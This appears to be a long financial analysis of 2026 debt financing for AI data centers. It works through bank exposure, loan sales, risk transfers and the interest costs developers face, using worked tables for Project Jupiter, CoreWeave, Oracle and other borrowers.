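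Suppose a bank has $4 billion of data center loans. Investors agree to cover the first $500 million of losses, or 12.5% of the loans, and hand over that amount in cash as security. The bank keeps the loans and pays the investors 10% of the $500 million each year, or $50 million.

| Loss on the loans | Investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
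| $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $700 million | $500 million | $200 million |

The deal also reduces the capital that regulators require. If the bank needs capital equal to 10% of its loans, it has to hold $400 million against this pool. After the deal, the investors' cash covers the first $500 million of losses. Regulators might then count the other $3.5 billion at only a fifth of its value, so the bank would need $70 million. That would free $330 million of capital for other loans.

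The freed capital costs about 15% a year ($50 million ÷ $330 million), before counting any interest the bank earns on the investors' cash. This is expensive if the bank only wants capital. It makes more sense for a bank that has also reached its limit on data center loans and wants protection without selling its loans at a discount.

Risk transfers work best on pools of hundreds of small loans, where a few defaults do little damage. A pool of data center loans may contain only a dozen large loans, many for data centers with the same tenant. In the example above, two failed loans could use up the whole $500 million. Some of the risk can return to the banking system, because investors sometimes borrow from other banks to buy into these deals.

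According to SnipVote, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese banks MUFG and SMBC were trying to shift the risk of data center loans in October. It is unclear how much of this involved risk transfers rather than ordinary sales. Banks were also buying credit default swaps on technology companies to shift that risk, though the market for these swaps is small.

### What Project Jupiter could cost one bank

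Project Jupiter is the best example of a data center loan that has lost value. Its $18 billion of loans were priced at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in late September, before the developers asked to delay a hearing on its power plant permit. By mid-November, people involved in loan sales expected a price of about 85 cents, according to Sing Tao Daily. The table shows the loss per bank if 20 banks each held $900 million of the loans.

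| Price per dollar of loan | Total loss | Loss per bank | Share of $100 billion of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 cents | $1.6 billion | $81 million | 0.08% |
| 89 cents | $2.0 billion | $99 million | 0.10% |
| 85 cents | $2.7 billion | $135 million | 0.14% |

A regional bank with $10 billion of capital would lose between 0.8% and 1.4% of it. Even if the project defaulted and lenders recovered only 60 cents on the dollar, each bank with an equal share would lose $360 million, or 3.6% of the regional bank's capital. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, has well over $200 billion of capital, so a $360 million loss would be less than 0.2% of it.

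The real shares are probably very unequal. The Dutch bank ING was selling a Jupiter loan of only $25 million in November, while the banks that arranged the deal may still hold much more than $900 million each.

Some of these losses may not appear in the banks' accounts for a long time. A bank that plans to hold a loan until it is repaid records it at roughly face value, minus an allowance for expected defaults. If the bank decides to sell the loan, it must mark it down when the market price falls below that recorded value, so two banks with identical Jupiter loans could report very different results.

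### The sales by ING and Société Générale

ING put about $500 million of data center loans up for auction in November. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) describes a package of 12 loans, with bids of at least $10 million due by November 19. The borrowers included Project Jupiter and the data center operators Vantage and CyrusOne. Banks often sell loans to free up capital or reduce their exposure to an industry, but they rarely auction so many data center loans together.

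The French bank Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of loans tied to the Oracle sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Both banks had been working on their sales for months, according to 星島日報, but the US midterm elections made them hurry. The Democrats' large victory led investors to expect tighter rules for data centers, and banks wanted to reduce their holdings before the end of the year.

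People familiar with the sales described them as routine portfolio management rather than an escape from bad loans. The prices mostly support that. Société Générale would lose at most $30 million if it sold its $300 million at 90 cents on the dollar or better. ING would lose less than $4 million if it sold its $25 million Jupiter loan at 85 cents.

The results of the two sales, including the prices and buyers, do not appear to be public. On December 1, The News International's *SocGen announces AI slowdown* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Société Générale would tighten its standards for data center loans. The bank had provided €7.2 billion of data center financing in 2026 and had already sold more than half of it to investors. Anne-Christine Champion, who helps run its investment banking division, said of a slowdown in the industry, "we don't see it yet fully, but we expect it."

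A bank that sold more than half of its loans can evidently still find buyers, so the tighter standards suggest doubts about future projects more than problems with existing loans.

These sales are only indirect evidence about US banks. They help establish a price, because European, Japanese and American banks often own parts of the same loans. But they don't show how much of the debt JPMorgan or Morgan Stanley still holds, or whether either would sell at 90 cents on the dollar.

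### Whether losses could threaten US banks

The Fed's November report described the banking system as sound and resilient, with capital near record levels. Large banks' tier 1 capital totaled roughly $1.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion, based on the Chicago Fed's figures of $450 billion as 25% of that capital and $150 billion as 9%. The estimate is approximate because the percentages are averages across banks of different sizes.

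The next table applies three levels of loss to the Fed's $1 trillion figure for banks' exposure, assuming borrowers have drawn everything the banks promised them.

| Share of exposure that defaults | Loss on defaulted loans | Total loss | Share of $1.7 trillion of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | $20 billion | 1% |
| 10% | 40% | $40 billion | 2% |
| 25% | 60% | $150 billion | 9% |

Banks could cover the losses in the first two cases from their profits. The third case would be much more serious than its 9% loss of capital suggests, because banks can't use all their capital to absorb losses. Suppose a bank's capital equals 13% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are) and regulators restrict its dividends if that ratio falls below 11%. The bank could lose only about 15% of its capital before reaching that limit, and a 9% loss would use up more than half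 of that.

The third case would also probably require a collapse in the largest technology companies. The trillion dollars includes loans to some of the strongest borrowers in the world, and to utilities that have many customers besides data centers. Losses would more likely be concentrated among developers and private credit funds.

People who worry about the banks fear a chain of failures, which the Chicago Fed says might start with investors no longer funding unprofitable software companies. Those companies would then cut their spending on computing power. That would hurt chipmakers, power companies and data centers at the same time, so loans that looked unrelated would go bad together. At about a third of large banks, the amount promised in loans to power and semiconductor companies exceeds 20% of tier 1 capital.

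A sudden improvement in AI efficiency could have a similar effect if customers needed fewer chips and less electricity. A data center built for one tenant would be hard to rent to another, and its equipment might be out of date by then.

The Chicago Fed's loan data, which run to September 2025, showed no sign of this. Overdue loans to software companies came to less than 0.5% of tier 1 capital at every large bank, and those to power and semiconductor companies to less than 0.15%. In the first half of 2025, only 1.6% of data center space was vacant, a record low. But overdue loans are a late sign of trouble at data centers, because many borrowers don't have to repay any principal until construction is finished.

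In September and October 2026, the New York Fed asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about threats to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Their concerns included share prices and AI-powered cyberattacks as well as debt, so the survey doesn't measure expected loan losses. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have also begun reviewing banks' exposure to data center loans, according to 星島日報.

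Higher interest rates may cost US banks more than AI loans do. At the end of 2025, the market value of the banks' bonds was $300 billion less than the banks' accounts showed, according to the Federal Reserve. The 10-year Treasury yield has since risen by almost a percentage point, which has probably increased that loss by far more than the few billion dollars that Oracle-linked construction loans have lost. A bank can avoid the loss on its bonds by holding them to maturity, but not if it needs to sell them to cover losses elsewhere.

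On this evidence, AI loans alone are unlikely to cause a large US bank to fail. The danger could be greater for a smaller lender with an unusually large share of one project's loans, or for a bank that faced AI losses, falling bond prices and a recession at the same time.

### What banks don't disclose

Investors can't easily tell which banks are in that position. Fed governor Michael Barr warned in November that secrecy can make a selloff worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." If investors know that one bank has lost $2 billion on data centers but not which one, they may sell shares in all of them.

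The Chicago Fed could not see directly how data center loans were performing, because its data combine them with loans on warehouses and other industrial property. It also could not measure how much banks had lent to AI companies through private credit funds. The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion includes these funds, but it doesn't show how much any one bank has at stake.

The most useful disclosure would be each bank's data center loans, divided into money lent and money promised, with the largest tenants named. A bank with loans to 20 different developers would still be heavily exposed to Oracle if Oracle were the tenant for half of them. Banks would also need to report how much of the debt they had hoped to sell but still hold, and how much of the risk they had passed to investors. The Fed already tests large banks against a hypothetical recession every year, and it could add a case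 in which AI spending falls sharply. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that its staff had begun to model an AI disappointment, among other scenarios.

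## How dearer credit affects what gets built

For the richest AI builders, the arithmetic supports John Queen's argument that a company expecting AI to return 30% or more hardly minds another 50 to 100 basis points of interest. A $10 billion data center that returned 30% would earn $3 billion a year. An extra percentage point of interest on the full $10 billion would cost $100 million a year, about 3% of those earnings, and few companies would cancel a project over that.

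But Queen's argument applies only to companies that keep what the computing power earns. A developer who builds for a tenant receives rent that the lease usually fixes years in advance, so every extra dollar of interest comes out of the developer's profit. Higher borrowing costs therefore matter much more to developers than to Alphabet. They also matter more to neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out chips.

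In mid-October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders. But so far, more expensive credit has mainly raised the cost of the buildout, though it has also shrunk some deals at the weaker end of the market.

### Interest on a $10 billion data center

Two leases give a range for plausible rent. Meta will pay about $3.1 billion a year for its Hyperion campus, or 11.4% of the $27 billion development cost. Anthropic has leased a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for about $19 billion over 20 years. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that TeraWulf, the developer, plans to spend about $6 billion on the campus. The average yearly rent is therefore nearly 16% of the cost. At those rates, a $10 billion data center would earn $1.14 billion to $1.58 billion a year in rent.

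The table assumes that the developer borrows the full $10 billion and repays it in equal yearly installments over 20 years.

| Interest rate | First year's interest | Yearly payment, including principal | Left from rent of $1.14 billion | Left from rent of $1.58 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $550 million | $837 million | about $300 million | about $750 million |
| 6.5% | $650 million | $908 million | about $230 million | about $680 million |
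| 9% | $900 million | $1,095 million | about $45 million | about $490 million |

An extra 100 basis points costs the developer about $70 million a year, nearly a quarter of what it would have kept at the lower rent. At 9%, the lower rent covers the debt payments but leaves almost nothing for maintenance and property tax. The project would run short of cash at about 9.5% with the lower rent and at nearly 15% with the higher one.

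Developers normally put in some of their own money, which makes a high interest rate easier to bear. If a developer puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion, the lower rent leaves it about $470 million a year with a loan at 5.5% and $260 million with one at 9%. Its yearly cash return on the $2 billion falls from 24% to 13%, which is much worse, though some developers would still invest.

Developers can also pass higher interest on to tenants in new leases, especially while computing power is scarce. Developers who have signed a lease but haven't yet borrowed are the most exposed.

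### Down the credit ladder

Borrowing costs differ between companies by far more than the 37-point AI premium. The next table compares rates on debt with about five years to run. Oracle's maturity is an assumption. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reports five series of notes with coupons from 7.000% to 8.650%, and the 7.000% coupon most likely belongs to the series with the shortest maturity.

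| Borrower | Date in 2026 | Rate | Yearly interest on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | August | 4.875% | $488 million |
| Microsoft | October | 5.20% | $520 million |
| Meta | November | 5.85% | $585 million |
| Oracle | November | 7.00% | $700 million |
| Developer with CoreWeave as tenant | September | 9.25% | $925 million |
| CoreWeave, unsecured | late November | 17.9% | $1.79 billion |

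Treasury yields changed between these dates, so small gaps in the table mean little. CoreWeave's 17.9% is the yield on notes investors already hold, rather than the rate on a new loan.

The 9.25% bond raised $1.1 billion for a site near Richmond, Virginia. The site's backers include an affiliate of Blue Owl, and CoreWeave has leased all 76 megawatts for 15 years. Investors demanded about 2.7 percentage points more than the average yield on bonds with the same BB- rating, according to 华尔街见闻, which draws on Bloomberg. That adds about $30 million a year to the interest, bringing it to about $100 million. The rent averages $196 million a year, about twice the interest, so the project can still pay its lenders if CoreWeave pays its rent.

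Developers with strong tenants used to borrow at low rates. In June, Cipher Digital offered 6.25% on $810 million of junk bonds for a Texas data center that Amazon had leased for 15 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). The same month, Applied Digital paid 7% on bonds for a CoreWeave site. By September, the bitcoin miner CleanSpark had to pay a 7.875% coupon to build for Meta. Higher Treasury yields explain part of the increase.

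The 9.25% rate also has a precedent, since Applied Digital paid 10% in November 2025 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Developers kept building for CoreWeave after that, which is good evidence that a rate of 9% or 10% doesn't by itself stop construction.

Interest is already one of CoreWeave's largest costs. It came to $640 million in the second quarter of 2026, about a quarter of the company's $2.575 billion revenue. With interest costs this high, a further rise in rates could determine whether CoreWeave can afford another site.

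### When a good customer isn't enough

Volta was a six-month-old London start-up when it agreed a $10 billion data center deal with Anthropic in August 2026. *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026) reports that Volta also raised money from Nvidia at a $2.4 billion valuation. It then wanted to borrow $5 billion, more than twice that valuation.

*JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that JPMorgan was sounding out lenders by late August. Volta's first site is a hydro-powered campus in Norway that it leases from a bitcoin miner. Because Volta doesn't own the building, its lenders can't sell it if the company fails, so they have to rely mainly on Anthropic's payments and whatever equipment Volta owns.

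Nearly seven weeks later, the banks were marketing the debt with high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took both as signs of nervous lenders. Such provisions typically raise the interest rate if a company's rating falls or fails to reach an agreed level. The final terms do not appear to be public. If the rate were 9%, Volta would pay $450 million a year in interest, which over five years would use up more than a fifth of the $10 billion from Anthropic.

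The trading firm Jane Street is a more established customer, but its involvement didn't protect bondholders either. In mid-August, Zenith Arc, a developer backed by the investment firm Coatue Management and the start-up Fluidstack, sold bonds to build an Oklahoma data center for Jane Street. The sale raised about $2.25 billion, according to Cobo's *Jane Street Lease Backs $2.25 Billion Green Data Center Bond Issuance* (2026).

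Bonds for a data center linked to Jane Street sold at 99.5 cents on the dollar. Their price then fell, as Campbell reported in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*, and their yield rose above the yields on older bonds with the same rating. Investors probably worried less about Jane Street's ability to pay than about whether the developer would finish the building. The developer already had its money when the price fell, so the fall doesn't stop construction on that site, but it raises the yield investors will want on bonds for the next one.

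### What lenders now ask for

Lenders can make a project harder to build without raising its interest rate. Matt Brill of Invesco says they increasingly want faster repayment, finished sites, stronger leases and more collateral.

A shorter repayment period can raise a developer's yearly payments more than a higher interest rate does. A developer that borrows $1 billion at 8% and repays it in equal installments over 15 years pays $117 million a year. If it has to repay the loan over 10 years, it pays $149 million a year. The rate on the 15-year loan would have to rise above 12% to increase the yearly payment as much. The developer pays less interest in total over 10 years, but it needs a tenant whose rent covers the larger installments.

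CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds in September to build its site for Meta, and agreed to repay the principal faster, in installments. It sold the bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it received about $35 million less than it has to repay. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* called these terms big concessions.

All four junk-rated data center bonds issued between July and late September sold at a discount, compared with three of the 10 largest in the previous 12 months, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by 华尔街见闻. Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife, said investors had been much more accepting of deal terms at the start of the year.

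Investors' preference for finished sites most directly affects new construction. An investor who buys only the debt of completed data centers can help a developer repay a construction loan, but someone else, usually a bank, has to make that loan first. By September, Société Générale and the Japanese banks MUFG and SMBC had all become more careful about data center loans.

One banker thought Oracle's notice about Project Jupiter might lead some banks to ask for stricter protection. Stronger leases give tenants fewer ways to leave or delay rent, while more collateral often means a smaller loan against the same building. If a bank lends 70% of the cost of a $10 billion project instead of 80%, the developer has to find another $1 billion. A large investment firm can do that, but a former bitcoin miner may not be able to.

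Lenders haven't tightened terms everywhere. Asthana (2026) reports in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* that competition to finance digital infrastructure is putting pressure on lender protections, and that investors in Asia may be relying on untested assumptions about refinancing.

### The sell-off of November 5

The Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4% on November 5, erasing $2.5 trillion of market value. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the fall mainly to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Investors feared that the winners, including many new governors, would slow data center construction. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* also cites high share prices.

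Credit made the fall worse for some companies. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money, and investors doubted whether the huge sums going into AI would pay off. Companies with weaker credit generally fell further. Alphabet and Amazon each fell 2.2%, Oracle fell about 7%, and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell 10% and 15%.

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years with credit default swaps (CDS) reached a record 1,268 basis points a year. Under the usual assumption that lenders lose 60% in a default, that implies a nearly 70% chance of default within five years, though CDS prices tend to overstate the odds.

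A lower share price can restrict building too, because companies sell shares when borrowing is expensive. CoreWeave announced in September that it would sell up to 35 million shares. At its November 5 price of $43.66, those shares would raise about $1.5 billion. The price had at least halved since October 6, when the same shares would have raised at least $3 billion.

UBS estimated that construction pauses, which result from politics and permits, could put about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. No one has shown that the AI premium has nearly as large an effect. If construction slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown credit caused.

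### Other ways to raise money

The strongest companies have adapted by borrowing abroad. Foreign currencies account for about 36% of Amazon's bond sales in 2026 and 44% of Alphabet's, according to Brill's figures. The main benefit is a wider pool of buyers. A euro bond often has a lower coupon than a dollar bond, but a company that needs dollars usually gives up most of the saving when it pays a bank to convert the interest and principal at fixed exchange rates.

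Oracle turned to shareholders as well as lenders, pricing $10 billion of new shares and $10 billion of notes on November 2, according to Oracle (2026). It will pay between $700 million and $865 million a year in interest on the notes, depending on how much it sold at each maturity. The notes and Meta's bond sale on November 3 brought the five hyperscalers' dollar bond sales for the year to about $208 billion.

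Selling the shares was also expensive. Oracle priced them at $116, 11.2% below their closing price on October 30, so it received almost $1.3 billion less than their market value that day. *Oracle Rallies 6%* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the stock rose about 6% the day after the pricing because investors no longer had to worry about when the sale would come. By November 5, the stock had fallen to $115.16, just below what the buyers had paid.

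Oracle promised investors a hard cap on new fundraising through 2030. Five days later, its $20 billion sale reached that cap, according to Ehsan (2026), *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*. If Oracle keeps the promise, it will have to pay for further growth with its own cash flow, customers' advance payments and other companies' money. The promise, as well as Oracle's interest bill, may therefore limit how much it builds.

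Oracle is already relying on partners for capital. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Oracle's managers have said capital "does not all have to flow from Oracle's side." A supplier might buy the chips, for example, and let Oracle pay for them over time. This keeps debt off Oracle's balance sheet but doesn't make it cheaper. If a partner borrows $10 billion at 9% when Oracle could have borrowed at 7%, the project costs an extra $200 million a year, and the partner will try to recover that from Oracle.

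Queen told Chief Investment Officer that he turns down bonds if he dislikes a company's plans for selling debt or how its managers think about credit markets. If enough investors did the same, a company that ignored its spread could eventually run out of buyers for its bonds.

### Projects that shrank or changed hands

In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Lenders had pushed for stricter lease and debt terms because they were worried about Oracle's debts. Oracle said the developer, Related Digital, had chosen another investor and that the project was on schedule.

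Market participants cited by 华尔街见闻 said that, as of late September 2026, no major financing had been withdrawn because of weak prices. Minnaar said many developers were racing to open as much capacity as possible and treated borrowing costs as secondary. When a site loses a tenant, another company may want it. 华尔街见闻 reported in an August headline that Anthropic was committing $45 billion to take over a campus that Microsoft had left.

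Borrowing slowed only a little over the summer. Developers sold $26.6 billion of junk bonds for US AI infrastructure in the first four months of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*. The total had reached about $55 billion by late September. If the two counts cover the same kinds of bonds, average monthly sales fell from about $6.7 billion to about $5.7 billion.

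The clearest case of a borrower refusing to pay more was QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns. In November, it had planned to raise about $800 million but settled for $300 million, made up of $100 million of seven-year debt at 2.45 percentage points over its benchmark and a planned $200 million bank loan. Some investors thought the yield was too low, and others already held a lot of QTS's debt, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

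An extra half a percentage point on the $500 million QTS didn't raise would have cost it only $2.5 million a year. QTS may have refused to pay it because the higher spread would have become the starting point for its next deal. The smaller sale doesn't show that QTS built less, since its owner, Blackstone, can find money elsewhere.

Small developers without such an owner are more likely to get no loan at all. One banker told The Information that investors who once accepted long construction periods and inexperienced developers could now earn similar yields on safer bonds. Some projects were also close to no longer making financial sense. If a project has to return 12% and its debt costs nearly that much, the developer takes the construction risk for almost no profit. Projects that fail at this stage rarely make the news, so the lack of reported cancellations probably understates the effect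 of dearer credit.

Lenders still had money for deals they liked after the November sell-off. Banks first offered CoreWeave's latest Meta-backed loan at 3.25 percentage points over the benchmark, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). Demand was strong enough for the banks to cut that to 3 points, which saves CoreWeave about $11 million a year.

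TeraWulf's bond sale for the Kentucky campus will be a harder test, because the buildings won't be finished until 2028. In early December the company was preparing to sell about $5 billion of junk bonds, with Google guaranteeing the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. At 9%, interest would be $450 million a year, less than half the average annual rent of $950 million. The project could therefore afford a much higher rate than the 7.75% TeraWulf paid in October 2025, if TeraWulf can find enough buyers for the bonds.
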